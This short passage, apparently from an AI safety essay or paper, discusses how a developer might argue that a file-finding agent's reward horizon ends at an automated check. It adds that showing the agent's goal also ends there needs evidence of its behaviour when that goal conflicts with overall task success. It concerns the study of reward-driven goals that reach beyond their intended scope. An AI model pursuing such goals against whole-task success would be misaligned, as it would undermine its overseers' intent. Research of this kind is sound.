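For the file-finder, the developer might adequately describe the scoring by saying that a program compared the named file with the known fault before the orchestrator read the report, and that nothing later affected the score. The developer would add that these weights had never been trained on the outcome of a whole task, in any role, and that nobody had used such outcomes to choose the checkpoint. This would establish that the reward's horizon ends at the check. Showing that the file-finder's goal also ends there would require evidence of how it behaves when that goal conflicts with the success of the whole task.
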